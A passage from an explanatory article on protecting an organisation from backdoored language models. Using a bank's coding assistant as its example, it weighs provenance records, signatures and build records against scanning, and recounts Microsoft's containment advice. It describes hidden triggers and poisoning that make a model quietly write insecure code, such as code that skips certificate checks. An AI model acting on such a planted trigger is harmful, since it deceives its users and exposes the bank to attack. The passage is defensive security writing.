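Provenance is the verifiable record of where a model came from and how it was changed. It is stronger evidence than a clean scan because it can rule out whole groups of attackers. If the bank confirms that its file is identical to the one the supplier released, nobody tampered with the file on the way, with any trigger or method. A clean scan shows only that the scanner didn't find the signs it looks for. For example, no efficient test of a model's answers can reveal Goldwasser and colleagues' signature hook.

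Provenance doesn't prove that a model is clean either. The supplier itself may have planted a hook, or may have collected a stranger's poisoned web page by mistake. But the bank can use provenance to find out who had an opportunity to plant a hook and which earlier versions to compare.

A digital signature on the weights is a sensible start, but an attacker can leave the weights alone and change another part of the package. The signature would have to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, including the adapters, the files that split text into tokens and format conversations, and any code. Even then, whoever holds the signing key can sign a bad file, as Jia Tan did with XZ.

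The signature therefore needs a build record, which would have to identify:

- the base model, by its fingerprint as well as its name
- the exact datasets for each stage of training, including the comparisons used in preference training
- the training code and settings
- every later change, such as compression or combining the model with an adapter, and who made it

Each organisation in the chain should sign its own step when carrying it out. A supplier that writes the whole record at the end could leave out an inconvenient step, or might not know that a contractor had used somebody else's model. For the bank's assistant, the laboratory would sign the original model, the firm that specialised it for programming would sign its training data and result, and the distributor would sign only an unchanged copy.

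These records are only as reliable as the checks on them. Because large models don't have reproducible builds, the bank would still depend on the supplier's account of the main training run, or on an auditor with access to the supplier's systems. With a hosted model, the bank can't even confirm that its programmers are using the file listed in the record.

Because a hook may survive all of this, Microsoft also recommends limiting the damage it can do, Help Net Security reports. Microsoft advises operators to give agents only the permissions they need, run agent-written code in isolation, restrict outgoing network traffic and require a person to approve risky actions. These measures would help a lot against a hook that downloads an attacker's program, but less in the bank's case, where the assistant is supposed to write code and writes it badly. However, a missing certificate check is a well-known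 weakness, and ordinary code-scanning software can look for it in every program the assistant produces, even if nobody knows the trigger phrase.
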